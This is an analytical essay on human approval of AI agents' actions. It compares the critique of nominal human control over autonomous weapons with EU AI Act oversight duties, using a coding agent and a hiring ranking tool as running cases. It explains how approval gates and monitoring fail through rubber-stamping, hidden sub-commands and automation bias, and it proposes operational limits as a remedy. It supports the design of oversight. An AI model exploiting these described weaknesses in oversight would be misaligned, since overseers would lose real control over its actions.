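# Judging human oversight of AI agents: what the critique of human control over weapons teaches, and where it does not apply

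## Background: human approval of machine decisions, in war and in civilian life

Human oversight of an AI system means any arrangement that lets people monitor the system, intervene, override it or stop it. The simplest form is approval, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Militaries use approval for drone strikes, employers use it for hiring, and software companies use it for programs that act on a customer's computer.

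A law or product that makes a person approve each decision ensures, at a minimum, that somebody was present and gave an answer. The people who write such rules usually also want that person to catch the machine's mistakes or be accountable for the result, but requiring approval guarantees neither. Critics of automated weapons have been arguing about this gap since about 2012, and much of what they worked out is more about the act of approving than about weapons.

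The first of two invented but ordinary civilian cases involves a software developer who asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code and forms a plan that involves running commands on the developer's own computer. Before running each command, it displays the command and asks the developer to allow or refuse it. Most of the commands are harmless, such as one that lists the files in a folder. One of them, late in the afternoon, would wipe a database, and it appears in the same small box as the others.

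In the other case, three hundred people apply for a job as a warehouse supervisor. A ranking tool scores the applications and puts them in order. A manager looks at the first twenty names, perhaps swaps two of them, and signs off the list. In doing so, she also approves the rejection of the other two hundred and eighty applicants, whose files she has not opened.

The coding assistant is an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The ranking tool is not an agent because it only produces a list. Agents are now used well beyond programming. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance for companies that deploy them, and Fintech News Singapore lists uses such as updating databases, processing transactions and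 making payments. An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. An approver is a person who is asked for consent, so the developer and the hiring manager are both approvers.

In the coding case, the approver is also the customer. The AI researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents that ask permission as they go blur the line between user and overseer. The developer wants the bug fixed by evening, but also has to refuse permission when the agent proposes something wrong. The manager has a milder version of the same conflict because she wants the vacancy filled, though a bad ranking mostly hurts an applicant who never sees the screen.

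### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, officers and lawyers usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person has made some choice. The *Defense Primer* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a summary of US policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of certain guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that a human operator has identified. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself and can halt it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who watches while the car manages its speed and distance. With the human out of the loop, the system chooses and carries out its actions without further intervention once someone has switched it on. An example is a coding agent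 that works overnight with its permission prompts turned off.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using this vocabulary, partly because a person's place depends on which decisions the loop is taken to include. The same driver is in the loop if the decision includes switching on the cruise control and steering the car. Both civilian cases have the same problem. A developer who allows the command "run the test script" is in the loop for that command, but the script may contain fifty more that never prompt the developer for approval. The hiring manager is in the loop for the shortlist but not for the scoring.

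Military definitions of a weapon with a human in the loop disagree on the point that matters most for approval, which is whether the human must select the target. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) includes any robot that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The US directive summarised by the Congressional Research Service is stricter and requires the human operator to have selected the target. A machine that proposes a target and waits for approval meets the Human Rights Watch definition. It meets the US definition only if approving a proposal counts as selecting the target, and the dispute about approval gates is almost entirely about whether it does.

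The idea of a human in the loop predates the debate about autonomous weapons. DiNapoli finds the term in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Mitchell and her co-authors distinguish three traditions in how the term is used. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply feedback or labels from which a model learns. A developer answering a single approval prompt from an AI agent can now have all three roles, and the answer may become training data.

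Civilian policy took up the same terms, but their meanings shifted. The ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 list human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop among the ways to achieve oversight. In their section *Human Agency and Oversight*, "in the loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "On the loop" covers human intervention during design and monitoring during operation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the legal and moral side of these arrangements, uses "on the loop" more narrowly, for a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. Two officials can therefore agree to keep a human on the loop while one means a design review and the other means a supervisor who can intervene while the system runs.

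Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that European civilian policy took its idea of oversight from the military, and nothing here shows that it did. The comparison with weapons has to rest on the similarity of the tasks. In both, a machine proposes an action that may be hard to undo, and a person with little time and incomplete information must decide whether to approve it.

DiNapoli's other, more damaging complaint is that the loop vocabulary sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. A developer who presses "allow" without reading the command counts as in the loop, just like one who studies each command.

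### What "meaningful" was meant to exclude

In 2013 the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 addressed that missing threshold. In March of that year a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". That assurance was hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's own 2011 doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The note called it only a small technical step to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without a supervisor's approval, and stated that this could be entirely legal.

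In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. A bare promise of human control would therefore rule out almost no weapons. The group asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which it said had three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information, including why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

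Pressing a button meets the requirement of a positive action, and a signature in a log may go some way towards accountability, but neither gives the person the required information. Article 36 (2016) stated in a background paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude such cases.

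The worry predated the phrase "meaningful human control" and was not limited to campaigners. Human Rights Watch had already quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots, as saying that a human override would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. It also classed weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini note that earlier documents had also mentioned human control, but credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate.

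Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 largely agreed, but said "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out the elements of control. The US directive asks for "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force, and the US government defended that word in a 2018 paper because it is flexible. The loss of the words "over individual attacks" seems more serious. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014 that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without them, so readers no longer knew what the human was supposed to control. The omission would do the same harm at an approval gate. A developer has control over her agent in the sense that she can close the window, but this doesn't give her control over the specific command that wipes the database.

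Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, raised different objections. She argued that the laws of war already require the information Article 36 asks for, that a compulsory human action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the event and so has no effect on how the system behaves. The point about speed applies fully to coding agents, since an agent that stops at every command is much less useful. The point about accountability looks too strong if people take more care when they expect to answer for the result, but Trabucco is right that naming a responsible person does not by itself change what the machine does. She proposes looking at the people involved earlier, namely the designers who set the system's limits and the planners who chose where to use it.

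European regulators now also use "meaningful" to describe human oversight of civilian systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its guide to human oversight of automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and contrasts it with a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. Article 36 draws a similar contrast but uses a different standard. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word, unlike "effective", does not depend on outcomes. The EDPS includes an outcome in its definition, so an auditor can measure whether decisions are better with the human than without.

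The failure that all these authors have in mind is now called "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that delegates to the UN talks have been discussing it. Boardman and McNeish use the term for cases in which an organisation includes a human mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, while the human has little or no power over what happens. They attribute nominal control to too little time, too little understanding or too little ability to affect the system.

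Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Designers of approval gates do well to distinguish it from nominal control. A manager who has only ten minutes and no access to the applications has nominal control. With a free afternoon, every file and full authority to reorder the list, she may still approve it unchanged because the tool has usually been right. Singapore's framework, according to Fintech News Singapore, describes this risk as over-trust in systems that have performed reliably in the past. Relaxing after a hundred sound proposals is a reasonable response to the evidence, but the gate exists to catch the rare unsound one.

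### Why scholars of technology took up weapons

Much of the sharpest criticism of nominal control comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use technologies and how technologies divide work and responsibility between people and machines. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *What is STS?* describes two streams of research in the field. One is about science and technology as social institutions, and includes questions such as what makes a scientific fact credible. The other is about their effects and control, including who should take part in decisions about them.

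The field studied weapons long before AI systems proposed targets. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggests that the book's account of accuracy in military testing may apply to newer technologies, including AI.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto before she turned to weapons. Her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* criticised the view of human action that AI researchers and designers of interactive machines relied on, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Lucy Suchman*. In *Openings*, Suchman (2018) says she turned to weapons partly for political reasons, because as a US citizen she felt implicated in American militarism. The other link between her earlier work and weapons was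 the military term "situational awareness", which means that the approver understands the case at hand well enough to judge whether an action is right. A soldier needs it to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

In April 2016 Suchman told the UN talks that nobody could automate this capacity. She argued that rules such as the laws of war presuppose the judgment needed to apply them and do not supply it. She extends the point to any other directive that people write, which would include a hiring policy or a list of permitted commands. She added that AI would lack such judgment for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks much less safe now than it did in 2018, but her point about rules does not depend on it. She was also in close contact with the campaigners, and she belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, as Article 36's staff did in 2013.

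Anyone designing or auditing an approval step can start with what the law requires, then describe the whole arrangement around the approver, and then check what she can know and whether she has the time and power to refuse. The next steps are to measure how many errors she stops and ask who takes the blame for the rest. The designer or auditor can then use the answers to judge how far the comparison with weapons holds and what to do with an approval step that does not work.

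## What the rules require of human oversight, and when they reach an AI agent

In Europe, the main civilian law on human oversight is the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include hiring tools but exclude most coding agents. The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers to common questions, gives the example of a CV-screening tool, whose developer is a provider and which a bank uses as a deployer. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The manager is one of the "natural persons" to whom the employer assigns oversight, and is not herself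 a provider or deployer.

Article 14 governs how the provider builds the system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer uses it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Lawmakers amended much of the Act that month but did not change this article.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. "Effectively" is the most demanding word in the article, which does not specify how effective oversight must be. The duty also concerns only what people are able to do, so a ranking tool that lets a manager open every file and reorder the list could satisfy paragraph 1 even if no manager ever does either.

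Paragraph 2 says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. This makes oversight a final safeguard, and a difficult one, because the manager must catch errors that the provider's own engineers failed to remove.

The same paragraph extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An auditor may be able to use this definition. If a ranking tool's instructions tell managers to read each file before rejecting anyone, then signing off the list unread is a use that the provider did not intend but could easily foresee. On this interpretation,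 the provider has to design for managers who don't read the files. The interpretation is untested because the article does not apply yet.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a ranking tool could block sign-off until the manager has opened a sample of the rejected files, or the provider could instead tell employers to have a colleague reread a sample every month. The wording seems to let a provider rely on the deployer's measures alone, which is cheaper for the provider and shifts the work to an organisation that knows the tool less well.

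Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
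- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities matter to different degrees in the two running cases. A stop button is close to useless on the ranking tool, because the tool has finished its work before the manager sees the list. For a coding agent, it may be the most important ability and the hardest to provide. An agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database can leave the shop unable to take orders, so a halt in a safe state requires a way to undo or finish the step.

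The item on automation bias is weak. It requires the provider to help people stay aware of the bias but does not require the provider to reduce it, so a warning banner might be enough. Studies could test whether awareness helps people resist the bias, but the article's requirement is the same either way.

Nothing in these four paragraphs requires an approval gate. A provider can comply with a system that only has a competent human on the loop. The paragraphs contain no equivalent of Article 36's demand that a person start each attack by a positive action. An approval gate is also not enough to comply, because a box with "allow" and "refuse" provides only the ability to reject an output.

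Paragraph 5 is the exception, because it does require human approval before the deployer acts. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a fairly demanding requirement, since "separately" rules out a second official who merely countersigns, and "verified" implies some checking before the confirmation. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

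### From what must be possible to what must happen

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 2, the employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An assistant who may not change the order of the list lacks authority, so appointing her would breach the duty however much she knows about hiring. Paragraph 2 doesn't mention time. An employer who gives a manager ten minutes for three hundred applications has arguably failed to provide "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle this, and paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

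The provider must make it possible to override the ranking, and the employer must appoint someone capable of overriding it, but neither article explicitly requires that person to open an application. The first paragraph of Article 26 can close this gap, because it obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions require a manager to read the rejected applications, the employer must make sure that happens. If they only mention that she can, the employer has met its duty by giving her a way to override the ranking. An auditor would do well to read the instructions before observing anyone at work.

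The employer must also monitor how the system operates, keep any of the system's logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. All of this is useful to an auditor, but most of it concerns the system, and Article 26 does not require the employer to monitor the person overseeing it.

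Elsewhere in the Act, Article 11 comes closest to requiring proof that oversight catches errors. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it requires a provider's technical documentation to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The maker of the ranking tool therefore needs documentation demonstrating that people can oversee the tool effectively.

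It is unclear how much the file has to contain. A strict authority could expect trial results, such as how many planted errors a group of managers noticed, while a lenient one could accept screenshots of the override button. Neither Article 11 nor Article 14 requires a particular catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops) or prescribes a test for measuring it. Outside assessors are unlikely to supply either for hiring tools, because among the standalone systems that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body. The maker of the ranking tool does its own assessment, and authorities can inspect the file.

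The file also describes the tool in general and contains little about the particular manager, employer or workload. Conformity assessment covers the requirements on the system, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. So an employer could satisfy the letter of both articles with a trained and authorised manager who has never changed a ranking. Applying the European Data Protection Supervisor's outcome-based definition of meaningful oversight would reveal this problem, but the Act does not include that definition.

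### A human approver does not take a tool out of the high-risk class

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a standalone system high-risk, under eight areas. One area is employment, which includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a tool that ranks candidates remains high-risk even if a human signs off on the result, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and a human in the process doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding oversight can't exempt a system from that category.

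Law firms have read the draft the same way. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. This position seems right in light of the weapons debate. If a human signature were enough to take a tool out of the high-risk class, vendors would have a reason to add a nominal approver, and applicants would lose all the other safeguards as well.

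Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall within a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. The provider assesses whether its own system meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without displacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Human involvement can count as evidence that a condition is met. If a person has already finished the work, for instance, that helps to show that the system only improves it, but merely adding a person at the end does not help.

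The ranking tool fails these conditions. In the European Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, while software that scores or ranks its input is likely to influence the assessment too much. Supplying an official with the relevant legal provisions can count as preparation, but recommending a specific decision or evaluating the case cannot. The Article 6(3) exemption is also never available to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. A tool that predicts who will make a good warehouse supervisor profiles people in this sense.

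The provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the tool into several agents, either. Suppose one agent extracts work histories from the applications, another scores them and a third compiles the list. The Commission would assess the three agents as a single system, and the draft expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The extraction agent's work might seem merely clerical on its own, but the agent would have the same classification as the whole system.

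One passage on Article 6(3) describes good review more fully than Article 14 does. It covers tools that compare a finished human decision with past ones and flag discrepancies. These tools may not replace or influence the decision without "proper human review". The European Commission says this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and that the reviewer should consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The system should flag each discrepancy and give information about it. A manager who approves a ranking without opening any applications would fail this standard. But the standard governs a narrow exemption, and the Commission does not apply it to oversight of high-risk systems.

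Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Human involvement takes a decision outside that rule, but the EU's data protection authorities have long held that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test in the statute itself by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

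Wherever a human's presence lifts a legal restriction, lawmakers or regulators have had to specify what kind of presence counts. They had less reason to do so for the AI Act's high-risk class, because its duties apply whether or not the manager reads the files. The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so both laws apply. The 280 applicants whose files nobody opened may have a more direct complaint under Article 22, because their rejection looks solely automated even though a manager signed the list.

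The guidelines are a draft and do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's article, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The central point about human involvement follows closely from the structure of the Act, so a reversal would be surprising, but the finer examples could still change.

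### When the duties reach an AI agent

An ordinary coding agent that fixes an online shop is outside the high-risk class, because the Act classifies agents by their intended purpose and Annex III does not list software development. This holds even if the agent could ruin the shop by wiping its customer database. Annex III does list critical infrastructure, so an agent sold as a safety component for a water supply can be high-risk. The 2026 amendments narrowed the safety-component category by excluding systems that serve only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

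Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't require human oversight of the developer's agent. It asks her before running commands because its maker designed it that way. The maker can choose which commands trigger a prompt, let users switch the prompts off, or remove them in the next version without breaching the Act's oversight rules. The closest duty is in Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and requires the shop, as deployer, to support its staff in learning to deal with AI. The European Union loosened this duty in July 2026, adding that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

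The classification can change without any change to the software, because the intended purpose depends on how the provider describes the product. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission considers a system presented as broadly applicable to be high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) describes the effect as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing. If the maker of a coding agent starts selling it as an assistant for all office work, with a video of it shortlisting job candidates, Article 14 could apply to the product.

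This part of the draft is more open to dispute than the part on human approvers. An agent that can use a command line and a browser can do almost anything a clerk can do, so nearly every high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable. A broad reading of the paragraph would cover most general-purpose agents whose makers describe them loosely, but it could also be read narrowly, as penalizing only careless marketing.

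The user can trigger the change too. Suppose the hiring manager has no ranking tool and asks the developer to have the coding agent sift the applications. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report gives creating an agent to sift CVs as an example. The employer would then have to demonstrate that people can effectively oversee a system it did not build. It might get little help with this. The original maker normally has to share documentation and known failure modes with a new provider, but the amended Article 25 lifts that duty if the maker has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

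The amendments do mention agents, in a new annex that lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that assessment bodies can put on their applications for official designation. The listing is an administrative code and carries no oversight duty. For an agent in the high-risk class, the useful provision is still Article 14(3), which requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy. An agent that carries out fifty steps between prompts should need stronger measures than one that carries out two, although the Act doesn't specify which ones.

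### The timetable and the missing standards

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the systems in Annex III, which include the ranking tool, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Sources give different adoption dates for the Omnibus because several institutions acted in turn. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Official Journal. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force three days later.

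Lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that standards and national authorities were late. A harmonised standard is a technical specification from a European standards body. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to it, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard for Article 14 could matter more than the article's wording, because it could turn "effectively" into a test with a procedure and a threshold, or reduce it to a checklist of interface features.

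In July 2026 the European Union still described the standards as delayed and called on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, separate from those on classification. In Spain, providers can consult *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, the national AI supervisory agency.

Anyone auditing a hiring tool could also overlook an exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. The rules cover such a system only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. The exemption also covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that buys an established ranking tool could go on using it after December 2027 with no duty under Article 26 to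 appoint a competent overseer, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software makers revise their products often, so many tools will lose the exemption, but vendors now have a reason to argue that their updates are minor.

### Weapons, and limits that work without an attentive human

The AI Act does not apply to the weapons that started the debate about meaningful human control. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that defence remains largely a matter for the member states and that public international law governs defence policy. Article 14 therefore covers a tool that proposes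 supervisors to a manager but not a military drone that proposes targets to an officer.

A UN group of governmental experts works on international rules for the drone, and adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. The group's draft text of December 2025 took a different approach from Article 14 by including limits on which types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out. A commander sets such limits before launch, so they constrain the weapon even if the operator is tired, rushed or inclined to trust it.

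Article 14 has no real counterpart. It requires oversight to be proportionate to autonomy and risk, but caps neither. The intended purpose partly serves as a limit on targets, because a deployer must follow instructions that might confine a tool to certain jobs or stages of hiring. The provider largely decides whether the instructions contain such limits.

The closest match is Article 26(10), which covers police searches of recorded material with biometric identification. To use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect, police need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, generally beforehand or within 48 hours. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, and untargeted use is forbidden. These rules limit the operation itself, much as the UN draft does, and also require a human decision. So European lawmakers know how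 to write limits of this kind, but they reserved them for a use they considered unusually dangerous.

A designer can borrow the four limits from the UN draft without waiting for a law. For the coding agent, a limit on targets would be a list of the commands it may run and the files it may access. A limit on area would confine it to a copy of the shop's live database. Its permissions could expire after an hour, and it could have to ask for consent again after a set number of deletions. Then the command that wipes a database would destroy only the copy, even if the developer approved it without reading it.

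The ranking tool is harder to confine because its function includes rejecting real people, so it can't work only on a copy of the applicants' records. The employer could limit the number of engagements by letting the manager reject at most twenty people per signature. She would then have to sign fourteen times to reject 280 applicants, but she could still do so without opening a single file.

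## First step: describe the whole arrangement, not only the person who approves

Requiring fourteen signatures instead of one would change little for the manager, because other people have already decided what the score measures, where to divide the list and how much of each file to show beside a name. STS scholars who write about weapons argue that such choices determine most of what an approver can do, so they would examine those choices before examining the manager. Suchman (2016) presented the whole argument at the UN weapons talks that April, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*.

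### From rules to configurations

One premise is Suchman's point that a rule never fully specifies the action it requires, because it doesn't supply the judgment needed to apply it. She thinks the "strategic vagueness" of rules and directives makes them more useful, since a rule that leaves room for judgment can still work in situations nobody foresaw. She had argued this earlier in *Plans and Situated Actions* and *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). In the hiring case, the job description calls for "relevant supervisory experience", and somebody must decide whether nine years of running a hospital kitchen counts. Similarly, if the developer's team has a rule against touching live customer data, somebody must decide whether a query that locks the customer table for a minute breaks it.

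Suchman predicted that AI would lack such judgment because, in her view, a machine can direct itself only under conditions that its designers have specified unambiguously. She added that machine learning did not change this, because learning programs still needed data in specified formats. But a current coding agent can take an instruction like "leave the customers' data alone" and apply it, often sensibly, to commands that nobody listed in advance. This complicates approval, because the developer sees only the resulting command and may not know that the agent had to interpret the rule.

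The other premise is that the capacity to act well depends on more than the individual. Suchman describes autonomy as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies". A configuration is the arrangement of people, machines, data, rules and routines within which someone makes a decision. In a 2013 talk, Suchman (2016) traced the word partly to systems developers, who use "reconfiguring" to mean rearranging the connections between things. She also drew on the theorist Donna Haraway, who holds that every technology contains a picture of how people and things relate.

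Her example in the talk is Andrea, a civil engineer whom Suchman's group observed in the late 1990s designing a road interchange on a computer for California's transport department. Andrea had walked around the site, sat in community meetings and read the reports, and all of this shaped how she read the drawing on her screen. The drawing also let her do things she couldn't have done on a site visit. A newcomer with the same software and the same authority to approve the design would be a much worse judge of it.

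Designers can change a person's capacities by changing the machine. Suchman cites Natasha Schull's research on the gambling industry in Las Vegas, where developers keep reducing the movement that each bet requires so that people bet faster. A prompt that accepts a single keystroke probably makes people approve faster too, whether or not its designer intended that.

Suchman also adopts the theorist Karen Barad's far stronger thesis that individuals don't exist before their relations. An auditor can leave this aside, because the argument needs only the claim that what a person can do depends on what surrounds her, which few engineers would dispute.

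If applying a rule takes judgment, and the arrangement determines whether anyone can exercise it, then we learn little from the fact that a person approved something. Suchman concluded that the key question about life-critical systems is what conditions a configuration provides for human responsibility and accountability. A written question to speakers at the UN talks asked how to define the required level of human control. Suchman answered that the definition must rest on whether someone can make a deliberative judgment about the lawfulness of the targets.

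### The approver as one part of a larger system

Debates about oversight tend to examine one operator and one machine. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Suchman and Weber (2016) set out to expand that unit of analysis. They also objected to treating military automation as inevitable, because they saw it as the result of practices in which people can intervene. The same view helps with software settings, which tend to look like facts about the product even though somebody chose each one, or left it as it was, and could choose differently.

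The political theorist Elke Schwarz takes a bleaker view in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She criticizes the assumption that technologies are ready-to-use tools and that the user stays in charge of them. That assumption may suit a rifle, but it suits AI-assisted targeting much less well, because the machine's output shapes what the human considers in the first place. She borrows Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for systems in which the decisions of people and machines continually affect one another.

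One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The army stresses that the system doesn't determine who is hostile and only presents a list of "objects of interest" from which the operator chooses. But an operator can hardly choose an object that is missing from the list, just as the hiring manager can hardly choose a candidate who is missing from her first twenty names.

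Schwarz also notes that AI systems depend on frequent software updates, so an operator may never form a stable idea of how the system behaves. An auditor who inspects the arrangement in March may therefore see a different one from the one that produced a decision in January. Schwarz doubts that anyone can exercise morally meaningful control over weapons that use such systems, but she still defends meaningful human control as a legal concept because it can secure a minimum of human involvement.

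Hälterlein and Weber, in *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, argue that people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other, so agency arises in the whole assemblage of people and machines, and responsibility becomes hard to attribute. They analysed a screenshot of the interface of the Ethical AI Demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a multinational European project. They found a trade-off between human responsibility and the weapon's effectiveness, and concluded that effective human control isn't feasible unless the military gives up the speed it gains from automation. A single screenshot is thin evidence about a whole air combat system, though the trade-off is plausible.

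### A description, a standard and a political claim

These papers often describe how control works, set out what it should be like and criticise the institutions that promote it, all within a page. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and they may not all carry over from weapons to civilian software.

The critique describes control as distributed. Many people shape what a targeting system does, including the programmers who set its parameters, the workers who label its training data and the people whose data it learns from. The degree of distribution varies, and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, places such arrangements on a spectrum from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. The claim that control is distributed is empirical, and an auditor can check it for a hiring tool as readily as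 an officer can for a drone.

The standard is that approval counts as control only if the arrangement lets the approver exercise judgment. This doesn't follow from describing control as spread across many people and programs. Control over a bank's payments is spread out in the same way, and few customers want a clerk to deliberate over each transfer. In war the standard is strict because the decision is about a person's life. A coding agent mostly proposes commands that deserve no deliberation, and a developer who thought carefully about each file listing would have less attention left for a command that wipes the database. So the standard seems right for wiping a database or rejecting an applicant, but not for every action that needs approval.

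The political claim is that improving the approval step can legitimise a system that ought not to exist. Hälterlein and Weber complain that interested parties promote "explainable and responsible AI" instead of analysing the problem. In the Toronto talk, Suchman quotes the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that laws that prohibit crimes against civilians presuppose that a war without such crimes is possible, and so help sustain the idea of a "clean war". In *l/legal War* (2025), Suchman returns to her UN testimony and looks beyond arms control to the ways of framing war that sustain militarism.

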